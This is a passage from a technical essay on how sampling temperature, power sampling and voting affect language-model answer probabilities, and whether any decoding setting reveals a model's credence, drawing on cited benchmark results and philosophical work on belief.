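Most of the experimental work sharpens complete transcripts. These experiments bear directly on cluster probabilities, because the accuracy of a single sampled reply, averaged over a test, is the average probability of the correct cluster. Karan and Du used an exponent of 4 and reported these accuracies on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Token-level low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement-tuned model |
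|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

For the first model, the sampler raised the average probability of the correct answer by 25 percentage points without changing the model's parameters. Token-level temperature alone accounts for 19 of those points and requires almost no extra computation. The exponent was also chosen for its accuracy on the same kind of problem.

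The gains on code are less certain. Karan and Du list the same ordinary-sampling scores for both Qwen models, 32.9% on HumanEval (164 programming problems) and 27.8% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), so one row may have been copied by mistake. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) measured 64.0% for Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval with ordinary sampling and 76.2% with Karan and Du's method, a gain of 12 points compared with the 29 that Karan and Du reported.

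Azizi and colleagues' own sampler works like the one by Potraghloo and colleagues described earlier, with 64 candidate replies in parallel. It reached 71.5% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B and took 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 28 times for Karan and Du's method. Generating 64 separate replies and keeping the most probable one gave 67.0%.

For newer models that already reason at length, the advantage shrinks or disappears. Three groups tested this kind of parallel sampler on Qwen3-4B with MATH500:

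| | Ordinary sampling | Token-level low temperature | Parallel power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azizi and colleagues | 73.6% | 74.0% | 77.8% |
| Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* | 82.0% | 80.4% | 79.0% |
| Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* | 83.3% | 85.1% | 83.2% |

Power sampling gained four points in the set-up where ordinary sampling scored lowest, lost three in another and changed nothing in the last. Azizi and colleagues capped replies at 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off some of the model's longer reasoning. They warn that strong sharpening from the first token tends to make this model finish its reasoning too early, so they raise the exponent gradually over the first 100 tokens. In Ahmadi and colleagues' tests, which used an exponent of 2, parallel power sampling scored below ordinary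 sampling on four of five benchmarks.

Disappointing results for power sampling may reflect the power distribution, the program that approximates it, or both. According to Theodoropoulos and colleagues, Karan and Du's implementation rewrites a reply only up to its current length. Rewrites can shorten the reply but never lengthen it again, so the results drift towards short replies and never settle on the true power distribution. Theodoropoulos and colleagues fix the length limit and run several copies of the sampler at different exponents, which occasionally swap replies. A copy with a low exponent can then find a line of reasoning that a sharply focused copy would miss. On MATH500 with Qwen3-8B, ordinary sampling scored 83.9%, Karan and Du's method 82.2% and the swapping method 88.0%. A single copy given as much computation as the swapping method scored 85.6%.

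### More correct solutions, worse answers

Yang and colleagues studied how sharpening affects systems that generate several solutions and vote on the final answer. They tested Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral 3 8B Reasoning on 1,140 programming tasks in BigCodeBench, 498 competition problems in LiveAoPSBench and 503 university-level problems in PHYSICS. Each model generated eight solutions per problem at temperature 1 with top-k at 50. An ordinary vote counts the eight equally, while the "power" vote weights each solution by its probability cubed (p³), which corresponds to a whole-answer exponent of 4. Programs have no short final answer to vote on, so for BigCodeBench they chose the consensus by measuring similarity between complete replies.

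| Benchmark | Model | One solution | Equal vote | Power vote | Rank-based vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Nemotron | 17.5% | 24.4% | 22.5% | 24.6% |
| | Qwen | 34.4% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 37.7% |
| | Ministral | 29.1% | 33.4% | 34.8% | 34.9% |
| LiveAoPSBench | Nemotron | 21.5% | 34.1% | 15.7% | 33.1% |
| | Qwen | 59.2% | 64.7% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| | Ministral | 44.2% | 50.2% | 46.4% | 51.6% |
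| PHYSICS | Nemotron | 18.9% | 23.9% | 16.9% | 23.6% |
| | Qwen | 69.4% | 72.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| | Ministral | 36.0% | 43.2% | 39.3% | 43.7% |

The power vote did worse than the equal vote in seven of the nine settings, by up to 18.5 points. In one setting that Yang and colleagues examine closely, the average share of weight on correct solutions still rose from 0.433 to 0.464, but the average margin of the right answer over the strongest wrong answer fell from 0.132 to −0.072.

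Ministral's results on LiveAoPSBench suggest that the power vote had become a choice of the single most probable solution out of eight. If all the weight on every problem falls on one answer, the average correct share equals the accuracy of the vote, and the margin equals the correct share minus the wrong share. The power vote's accuracy was 46.4%, which would give a correct share of 0.464 and a margin of 0.464 − 0.536 = −0.072. Both match the reported figures to the last digit given.

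In these terms, a randomly chosen solution was right about 43% of the time, the most probable of eight 46%, and the most common answer among the eight 50%. Sharpening improved the individual solution but lost the benefit of the vote. *PiCSAR (2025)* selects a solution similarly, by adding the log-probability of the reasoning to that of the answer given the reasoning. In the example with six Canberra chains, such a rule picks Sydney.

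The collapse happens because the solutions are long. If two transcripts differ by 5 nats in log-probability, cubing their probabilities triples the gap and makes one weight about 3.3 million times the other. On a problem where the gap is 0.5 nats, the same exponent gives a ratio of only 4.5. Yang and colleagues call this a dose mismatch, in which one exponent hardly changes the weights on some problems but puts nearly all the weight on a single solution on others.

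Their remedy weights each solution by its rank among the eight, with weights that level off near the top. It did better than the equal vote in five settings, tied in one and lost at most a point in the other three. It removes the damage but improves little on the equal vote, which is some evidence that a transcript's probability gives little information about its answer beyond what the votes already give.

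The experiment is a weaker test of the power distribution itself, because eight solutions drawn at temperature 1 can't represent a distribution that sharp, whatever the weights. Yang and colleagues compared weighted votes with repeated power sampling, and the two gave the same answer on 99.6% of 1,118 questions. But the candidates they weighted came from a parallel power sampler, and accuracy on those questions was about 91%, so the comparison doesn't validate reweighting ordinarily sampled solutions to hard mathematics problems.

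Ahmadi and colleagues' results support the same conclusion for candidates that did come from a power sampler. They compared two ways of choosing a final answer. The first drew one candidate in proportion to its weight. The second merged identical replies, grouped the remaining ones by final answer, and returned the answer with the most distinct solutions. The second method did as well or better in 28 of 30 comparisons.

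### What an outsider can sample

Everything so far assumes that the analyst controls the sampler, but many of the strongest models run only on a provider's servers. The provider's interface may accept a temperature, fix it at one value, or accept it and ignore it. It may return token probabilities for the whole reply, for only the visible answer, or not at all. For example, the interface that Cecere and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 returned none. These practices vary between models from the same provider and can change with a release, so a published count should be reported with the model's exact version, the date, and the settings documented on that date.

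What an analyst can do with a set of replies depends on how much the interface reveals:

| What the analyst knows | What the count estimates | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 and no cut-off, reasoning included | The raw cluster probability for that model and prompt | None needed |
| Other settings, with token probabilities for reasoning and answer | The cluster probability under those settings | Reweighting, for small temperature changes |
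| Other settings, with token probabilities for the answer only | The cluster probability under those settings | None |
| Settings hidden | The share of this service's replies with that meaning | None |

Token probabilities for the visible answer don't help, because they are conditional on a chain of reasoning that the analyst can't see. Even full access helps only a little when the reasoning is long. In the earlier example of draws at T = 0.7, twenty uncertain choices cut the effective sample size to 19%, and a hundred would cut it to about 0.025%.

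An analyst can test whether a temperature setting has any effect by repeatedly asking a question with a one-token answer whose leading option appears in about 90% of replies. If the setting works and the reported values are accurate, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises that share to about 99%, and about fifty replies at each value are enough to detect the change at two standard errors. The test does not show whether the setting also applies to the reasoning. If a service applied it only to the visible answer, raising it to 2 in the two-chain example would lower the probability of Canberra from 0.600 to 0.585, and an analyst would need more than 8,000 replies at each value to detect that change.

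### Why temperature 0 still varies

At temperature 0 the software should always take the most probable token, so identical requests should give identical replies. Hydari and Iqbal list reasons why hosted models may not behave this way. Each time, the service may process a request alongside different requests from other users, run it on different hardware or numerical routines, or send it to a different version of the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only some of its sub-networks, the load on those sub-networks can also affect the reply. Fixing the random seed usually can't remove these differences in a managed service.

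Computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of a logit. This changes the choice of token only if two candidates are almost tied, but a long chain of reasoning can contain many near-ties. If a chain contains two, and each is equally likely to go either way, two runs make the same choice at both only one time in four. After the first disagreement, the runs continue from different text and may follow different lines of reasoning.

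The spread of replies at temperature 0 therefore can't be used to estimate a cluster's probability. In the two-chain example, the first choice is 0.6 against 0.4, far enough from a tie that every run would answer Canberra. If the split were 0.5001 against 0.4999, rounding could produce both answers in any proportion, depending on what else the servers were doing. Even if a hundred replies at temperature 0 were all Canberra, its probability could be 0.51 or 0.99.

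Repeated requests can mislead at higher temperatures too. If the seed is fixed and the service uses it, ten requests may return the same answer ten times, giving its meaning a share of 1. If the service divides requests evenly between two versions of a model, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 for Canberra, a large sample gives about 0.6, which is neither version's probability. Hydari and Iqbal note that a deployed system may also change its retrieved documents, memory or instructions between requests, so the model may be answering a different prompt each time.

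Such a count is still useful because it estimates how often this service gives a certain meaning in reply to this request during this period, which may be exactly what a user deciding whether to rely on the service wants to know. Its calibration can also be checked on questions with known answers. But when the settings are hidden, nobody can tell whether a share of 0.6 came from a raw probability of 0.6, a raw probability of 0.55 that the settings sharpened, or a mixture of two models, so the share should not be reported as the model's raw cluster probability.

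## Whether any setting gives the model's credence

If a language model has a credence about Australia's capital, changing the decoding settings shouldn't change it. Keeling and Street's reason is that the credence would presumably be in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, whereas the user sets the temperature. The share of replies that give each answer depends on both, so it can misrepresent whatever is in the weights. Cut-offs cause the same problem. An experimenter can make a model look as consistent as she likes by lowering top-p, because nearly all replies agree when it is close to 0.

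Keeling and Street use "credence" for a mental state that, together with desires, causes behaviour. They contrast this with a behaviourist reading, common in economics, on which a credence is a number that summarises a pattern of choices. They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models usually mean the mental state, because many of them want models to report it honestly. A model could become perfectly calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, without its figures expressing any confidence of its own.

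### Temperature 1 on the raw distribution

Nakkiran and colleagues sample at temperature 1 and treat the share of the largest cluster as the model's confidence. Keeling and Street call the training temperature, typically 1, the most obvious candidate for a non-arbitrary setting. Earlier sections support this choice, since at T = 1 the number of wordings doesn't distort a meaning's probability, and the pretraining loss scored exactly the T = 1 distribution.

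Neither fact settles whether any setting gives the model's credence. Applying the temperature after grouping answers by meaning also removes the effect of wording, and reward tuning breaks the link between the model's probabilities and the pretraining loss.

A better argument for temperature 1 comes from comparing related questions. Suppose that each city is a single token, and that the raw distribution gives "Sydney" 0.40 when someone asks for Australia's capital and "yes" 0.40 when someone asks whether the capital is Sydney, yes or no. At T = 0.5, "Sydney" gets 0.35 against two other cities, while "yes" gets 0.31 against "no" alone, because of the effect of splitting categories described earlier. If these probabilities were prices for a ticket that pays $1 if Sydney is the capital, a bettor could buy one for 31 cents and sell it back for 35. At T = 1 both prices are 40 cents, and no other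 positive temperature makes them equal.

This argument still works after grouping answers by meaning, and it doesn't depend on how developers number the temperature settings. If a developer halved every logit, the two prices would match at T = 0.5 instead of T = 1. An analyst could in principle find that setting without knowing how the developer trained the model.

But the argument assumes that the raw probabilities agree. A real model may give Sydney 0.40 in one question and 0.25 in the other, and then no temperature is likely to make all its answers consistent. Reward tuning can create such disagreements. Suppose the earlier tuning example, with a reward of 1 for right answers and a penalty strength of 0.5, also rewards "no" when the question is whether Sydney is the capital. The two probabilities for Sydney then agree at a temperature of about 1.6, but the two for Melbourne agree only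 at about 2.0, so no single temperature makes the tuned model's answers consistent.

The case for temperature 1 is therefore strongest for a base model that answers in a short phrase. Even then, as Keeling and Street point out, output probabilities are assigned to tokens, whereas a credence is in a proposition, and grouping answers by meaning only partly solves this problem. For example, a person may expect to read "Sydney" more often in a pupil's homework than in an answer key, but she has only one opinion about Australia's capital. Defenders of temperature 1 can reply that the prompt should make the text resemble a reliable source. But the result then depends on the analyst's choice of prompt, which, like the temperature, is not part of the model's weights.

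### A temperature fitted to known answers

Lamb and colleagues write that fitting the temperature to a new set of questions "adjusts the model's beliefs" to the uncertainty of that domain. They compare it with a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. This is appealing because a fitted temperature usually brings the model's confidence closer to its accuracy.

Suppose a weather forecaster's 90% forecasts come true 75% of the time. A listener who knows her record will treat her next 90% as 75%, but she still believes 90% and would still bet at those odds. Her own credence changes only if she studies her record and learns from it. Fitting a temperature is like the listener's correction, because it uses an answer key that the model doesn't have, and dividing the logits afterwards doesn't change the scores the network computes.

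Lamb and colleagues could reply that a temperature is a parameter like any other. Halving the weights of the last layer has the same effect as a temperature of 2, and most people would count the last layer as part of the model. But fitting the temperature on different question sets can then give one model two credences about the same question. Llama's fitted temperatures were 1.26 on TriviaQA and 2.00 on Natural Questions, and a question about which river flows through Vienna could appear in either set. If the leading answer has a raw probability of 0.90 and its only rival has 0.10, a temperature of 1.26 lowers the leading answer's probability to 0.85, and a temperature of 2.00 lowers it to 0.75.

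A frequency is measured over a class of questions, so a question that belongs to two classes can have two frequencies. Nakkiran and colleagues face a similar problem, because their argument has to assume separately for each test set that training left no easy improvement. But the choice of class changes the fitted probability itself, whereas it affects only whether the probability at T = 1 is calibrated. For someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, 0.75 may well be the better number, because it is the credence they should have in that answer given the model's record on similar questions.

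### Temperature as a rule of choice

Another possibility is that the model has one fixed belief and the temperature affects only how its replies follow from it. Psychologists and economists have long described human choices with the same formula as the softmax. In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the psychologist R. Duncan Luce assumed that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available. It follows that each option has a positive number, and that the chance of choosing it is its number divided by the total. Writing these numbers as exponentials gives

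$$P(a)=\frac{e^{u(a)/\theta}}{\sum_b e^{u(b)/\theta}}$$

Here u(a) is the value of option a to the chooser, and θ is the noise in her choices. As θ grows, she goes from nearly always taking the best option to choosing almost at random.

Some published methods fit the view that temperature is only a rule for choosing answers. Kuhn and colleagues and Cecere and colleagues both measured uncertainty with one set of decoding settings and generated the answer to be graded with another. Lamb and colleagues object that such set-ups mix "distinct model beliefs". If temperature is only a rule for choosing, both settings choose from the same belief, so the set-ups don't mix beliefs.

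The trouble is that the shares don't reveal what the belief is. The formula contains only the ratio of value to noise, so doubling both changes nothing. Suppose that a chooser answers "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40% of the time, that she considers no other city possible, and that the value of an answer to her is her credence that it is right. The difference between her two credences is then θ times ln 1.5, or 0.405θ:

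| Noise θ | Credence in Canberra that fits a 60% share |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.91 |

We can't tell these rows apart by sampling at one setting or by changing the temperature. At T = 2 the share of Canberra falls to 55% in every row, because temperature multiplies whatever noise was already there. The first position treats the raw share as the credence, which assumes that the value of an answer is the logarithm of the model's credence and that θ is 1. We can't confirm either assumption from the shares.

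Luce's rule also has a known weakness with duplicate options, which matters when one answer has several wordings. In a 1960 review of Luce's book, the economist Gérard Debreu imagined a music lover who likes a Debussy quartet and a Beethoven symphony equally. If she is offered a second recording of the symphony, the two recordings should split the symphony's share. Under the rule, each of the three options instead gets a third, so Beethoven's share rises from a half to two thirds. Two wordings of "Canberra" are like the two recordings. A sampler chooses among tokens and strings, whereas the supposed belief is about cities, so it is unclear which value of "Canberra" the rule would act on.

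Experimenters can measure a person's credence even when the person's choices are noisy. They offer a choice between a ticket that pays a dollar if Canberra is the capital and a ticket that pays a dollar if a ball drawn from an urn is red, and they vary the proportion of red balls. When the proportion equals the subject's credence, the two tickets have the same value to her, so she chooses each half the time, however noisy her choices are. Noise affects only how sharply her choices change around that point.

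An experimenter could put the same offer to a model and ask for one letter, A or B. The model's preferred letter would switch where the two letters have equal logits, and equal logits stay equal at every temperature. The switch would appear even under greedy decoding. Unlike the result of any of the counting methods, the number this gives would not depend on temperature.

The main objection, from Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), is that a language model can't receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. Its choice of letter may therefore reflect which ticket a person in the training text would take, or a preference for A. Swapping the letters would cancel a constant preference for one of them, but rephrasing the offer might still move the switch point.

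### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

If temperature is only a rule for choosing answers, a model might have accurate information about probabilities that its sampled answers don't show. In July 2026, Jang, Kim and Lee reported something close to this in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked GPT-4o to give one answer per request from a stated distribution, and repeated each request 200 times at temperature 1 with no cut-off. Told to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, the model answered A all 200 times. When they swapped the probabilities, it answered B all 200 times.

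They then read the token probabilities to see how far the raw distribution was from the one they had requested. The last column gives the temperature at which the top two options would have the requested ratio, assuming that the two highest logits belong to those options:

| Requested distribution | Most common answer at T = 1 | Gap between top two logits | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.30 | 100% | 14.75 | 17 |
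| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 98% | 3.75 | 7 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 100% | above 16 | at least 56 |
| 1 or 5 equally often, never 2, 3 or 4 | 100% | 9.21 | none |

These temperatures are calculated from the gaps, and nobody ran the model at them. OpenAI's interface accepts temperatures up to 2. At that maximum, B would appear in about one of every 1,600 replies to the first request. In the last row, only an infinite temperature would make the two options equally likely, and it would make the forbidden numbers just as likely as those two.

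The model did much better when the researchers asked for the whole distribution in one reply, either as a list of probabilities or as twenty example answers. Over five tasks, the average total variation distance from the requested distribution was 0.03, compared with 0.52 for single answers. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks, because the request stated the distribution and the model only had to repeat it. The lists of twenty were also in nearly the same order each time, so each list was one composed reply rather than twenty independent draws.

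A test on opinion surveys is more informative, since the request didn't contain the answer. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans. GPT-4o answered each question as 100 invented respondents with stated ages, incomes and politics, and separately estimated the distribution of answers in a single reply. The average distance from the real survey was 0.46 for the invented respondents and 0.22 for the estimate. The researchers also took 100 pairs of an invented respondent and a question and ran each pair 50 times. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57 of them.

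They also varied the decoding settings on 13 of the questions, again with 100 invented respondents for each:

| Temperature | Distance from survey | Top-p | Distance from survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.490 | 0.5 | 0.490 |
| 1.0 | 0.479 | 0.7 | 0.493 |
| 1.3 | 0.471 | 0.9 | 0.482 |
| 1.5 | 0.463 | 1.0 | 0.489 |

Both sweeps include the default setting, temperature 1 with no cut-off, which gave a distance of 0.479 in one run and 0.489 in the other. Chance alone can therefore shift the distance by about 0.01, enough to account for nearly all of the variation with top-p. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 seems to reduce the distance slightly. On the same questions, shuffling the answer options and rephrasing the question cut it from 0.481 to 0.374.

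Not every model collapses onto one answer. Jang and colleagues repeated the 70/30 request with five other post-trained models. GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer 77% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time. Base models matched the requested distributions better than their post-trained versions did. For Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average distance from five requested distributions was 0.19 or 0.20 before post-training and between 0.34 and 0.54 after it, although the base models also failed on the two hardest targets. For OLMo-2, whose developer released every stage, the distance rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after successive stages of post-training.

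The first OLMo-2 stage after pretraining was supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which normally uses log loss, so log loss alone doesn't preserve a model's ability to sample. The effect depends on which text is scored, and example answers to instructions may contain little of the variety needed for requests for random answers. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a Mistral model fine-tuned on examples stayed fairly well calibrated on factual questions, so a model can be calibrated on facts and still sample poorly.

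For post-trained models, these results count against treating the share at temperature 1 as a credence, since that share can be 100% even when the model can write 70%. They also count against using a single fitted temperature, because the four requests in the table need very different ones. The results are consistent with a fixed belief and a choice rule applied to it, but that rule can't be the sampler's temperature. The raw distribution is already concentrated on one answer before the software applies any temperature, so the choice must happen largely inside the network.

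The tasks limit how far these results apply to belief. Jang and colleagues exclude factual recall from their claims, and a model asked for a random answer isn't being asked what it thinks is true. A person who is 70% sure of rain will say "yes" every time someone asks whether it will rain, so her consistent answers don't show that she is certain. The survey estimates are about what Americans think, so the model's estimate that 30% of them agree with a statement isn't evidence that it gives the statement a credence of 0.3.

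### The model and the sampler as one speaker

Every reply from a chat service comes from the model, its sampler and its instructions together, and evaluators who report how often a service gives an answer treat that combination as the system they are measuring. On this view, the 54% share for Canberra at one setting and the 23% share at another describe two different systems. Each share is a disposition to assert, meaning how often the system would say that the capital is Canberra if asked.

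The view has advantages. The quantity is well defined, and anyone with access to the model can estimate it and check it against known answers. The view fits the behaviourist reading of credence better than the mentalist one, because it refers only to what the system does.

The betting argument looks like an objection, since a bettor could buy a ticket from the system at one temperature and sell it back at another. A defender can reply that a bettor can do the same with two people who disagree, and neither of them is irrational. But this reply fails when the bettor stays at one setting, because at T = 0.5 the same system loses money on the two questions about Sydney. The sampler avoids adding this kind of inconsistency only at temperature 1.

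Defenders could drop the demand for consistency, since people are often inconsistent too. The more serious difficulty is that assertion and belief follow different rules even in people. If two people are each 54% sure that the answer is Canberra, one may always answer "Canberra" while the other always says that she doesn't know. Their credences are equal, but their dispositions to assert "Canberra" are 1 and 0. Jang and colleagues' results add a further problem, because one system at one setting answered A every time when asked for a draw but gave 0.7 when asked for the distribution. The view gives no way to tell which of these two dispositions would be the credence.

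### What stays the same across settings

If the settings are arbitrary, one could count as part of the model's credence only those features of the answers that every reasonable setting preserves. Philosophers who accept imprecise credences already represent some beliefs by a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Cecere and colleagues' method of mixing temperatures is based on a related idea, but it averages over the settings and so hides any differences between their results.

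The running example shows how little this leaves. Canberra has six wordings, and the table gives the lowest and highest cluster probabilities over several families of settings:

| Settings allowed | Canberra | Sydney | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer temperature 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.50–0.57 | 0.37–0.44 | Canberra |
| Whole-answer temperature 0.5 to 2 | 0.23–0.67 | 0.24–0.75 | Either |
| Temperature 0.5 to 2, applied after grouping | 0.46–0.64 | 0.35–0.40 | Canberra |
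| Temperature 1 with any top-p | 0–0.57 | 0.40–1 | Either |

In the second row, which covers temperatures from 0.5 to 2, the two leading cities swap ranks at T ≈ 0.83, and only Melbourne's place as the least probable holds throughout. Canberra stays ahead in the first row only because the range is narrow and centred on 1. Someone who chooses that range needs a reason to prefer temperatures near 1, and would then be relying on the first position. Canberra also stays ahead in the third row, but there the analyst has decided in advance that temperature should act on meanings.

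Another problem is that the width of the ranges depends partly on how many ways the model can phrase an answer, whereas an imprecise credence is supposed to be wide when the evidence is thin or conflicting. Going from one wording of Canberra to twenty would widen the second row's range from 0.46–0.64 to 0.08–0.79, even though the model would have learned nothing new about Australia.

Agreement across settings can also mislead. Judging by the size of the logit gap, GPT-4o would answer A to the 70/30 request almost every time at any temperature up to 2 and with any top-p. Someone who checked only for stable results would conclude that the model is certain of A, but the results are stable because the raw distribution has collapsed onto A.

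A defender could avoid choosing a range of temperatures by looking for quantities that no temperature can change, such as the order of two one-token answers or the switch point in the bet with the urn. But the order gives only a comparison, and the switch point gives a number only if the model's choices between tickets mean what a person's would.

### Looking for belief inside the model

Keeling and Street doubt that three techniques give reliable evidence of a model's credence: asking the model how sure it is, counting its answers over many trials, and reading the probability of a token such as "True". The model's stated confidence depends on a random draw, so a single report can miss the credence by chance. The answer counts depend on the settings, and even at the training temperature, they argue, nobody has explained how a credence in the weights would reliably show up in the shares of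 answers. Getting from the probability of a token to a credence in a proposition takes a further step.

The first two objections have replies. Repeating the request averages out the random draw, but the result then depends on the settings again. Nakkiran and colleagues' account of pretraining partly meets the demand for a mechanism by explaining why a base model's shares should match frequencies when the model can predict its own answer. But it explains calibration rather than credence, since a calibrated imitator's shares would also match frequencies.

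Herrmann and Levinstein start with how economists measure people's beliefs. One method is to pay a forecaster by the Brier score. If she announces a probability x, she receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the statement is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.54 expects about 75 cents if she announces 0.54 and 62 cents if she announces 0.9, so she expects the most money when she announces her actual credence. This method fails for language models for the same reason the bet with the urn does. But researchers can read and alter every internal state of a model, which they can't do with a person.

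Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, a state that marks a claim as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the model uses to produce its text. Researchers often look for one with a probe, a small separate model used to predict from the internal state whether the claim is true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for calling such a representation belief-like, each of which can be met to a degree. It should be accurate where we would expect the model to have learned the truth, and coherent, so that a claim and its negation don't both come out as true. It should also be uniform across subjects, and the model should actually use it.

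Some critics reject the search for a model's credence, arguing that a language model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people track the truth in many matters because doing so helps them reproduce. Similarly, representing what is true may help a model predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may turn out to have no such representations, and think that talk of belief would then not be very useful.

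Reading the model's credence from an internal representation would avoid most of the difficulties in this section. Temperature and cut-offs act only after the network has finished computing, so for a given text the internal states are the same at every setting. Researchers can also test whether the model uses the representation by altering the internal state and checking how the raw probabilities change, which requires no sampling.

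The evidence so far is thin. Keeling and Street note that probes predict the truth of statements better than chance, which suggests that the model's internal states carry information about truth. But they point out that these states might not be beliefs, since a probe would succeed just as well if the model had something like desires that happened to correlate with what is true. The standard of use addresses part of this worry, because it asks what the state does in the computation. Keeling and Street add that a state that tracks truth may only distinguish true from false, without degrees.

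If the model has degrees of belief, expressing them as probabilities still requires a scale. Researchers usually train a probe on statements labelled true or false, and the fitting determines how an internal state is converted to a number between 0 and 1. A probability of 0.8 from the probe therefore depends on the researchers' labels, just as a fitted temperature does. Without the labels, the internal state might show only that the model favours Canberra over Sydney.

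Coherence could supply part of the missing scale. If the model represents Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne as the only candidates, its three credences should add up to 1, and its credence that the capital isn't Sydney should equal the sum of its credences in Canberra and Melbourne. As with the related questions at T = 0.5, a wrongly stretched scale would break these sums. An analyst could look for the scale on which they hold, using the model's states and no answer key. This would work only if one scale satisfied many such sums at once. It could fail as in the example of the tuned model, where two comparisons required different temperatures, 1.6 and 2.0.

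For models that reason before answering, the settings can affect the internal states, because temperature changes which chain of reasoning the model writes and then reads. In the earlier two-chain example, a probe applied after the reasoning would probably find the model nearly sure of Canberra in some runs and nearly sure of Sydney in others. A probe applied before the reasoning would give the same result at every temperature, but the model would not yet have worked out its answer.
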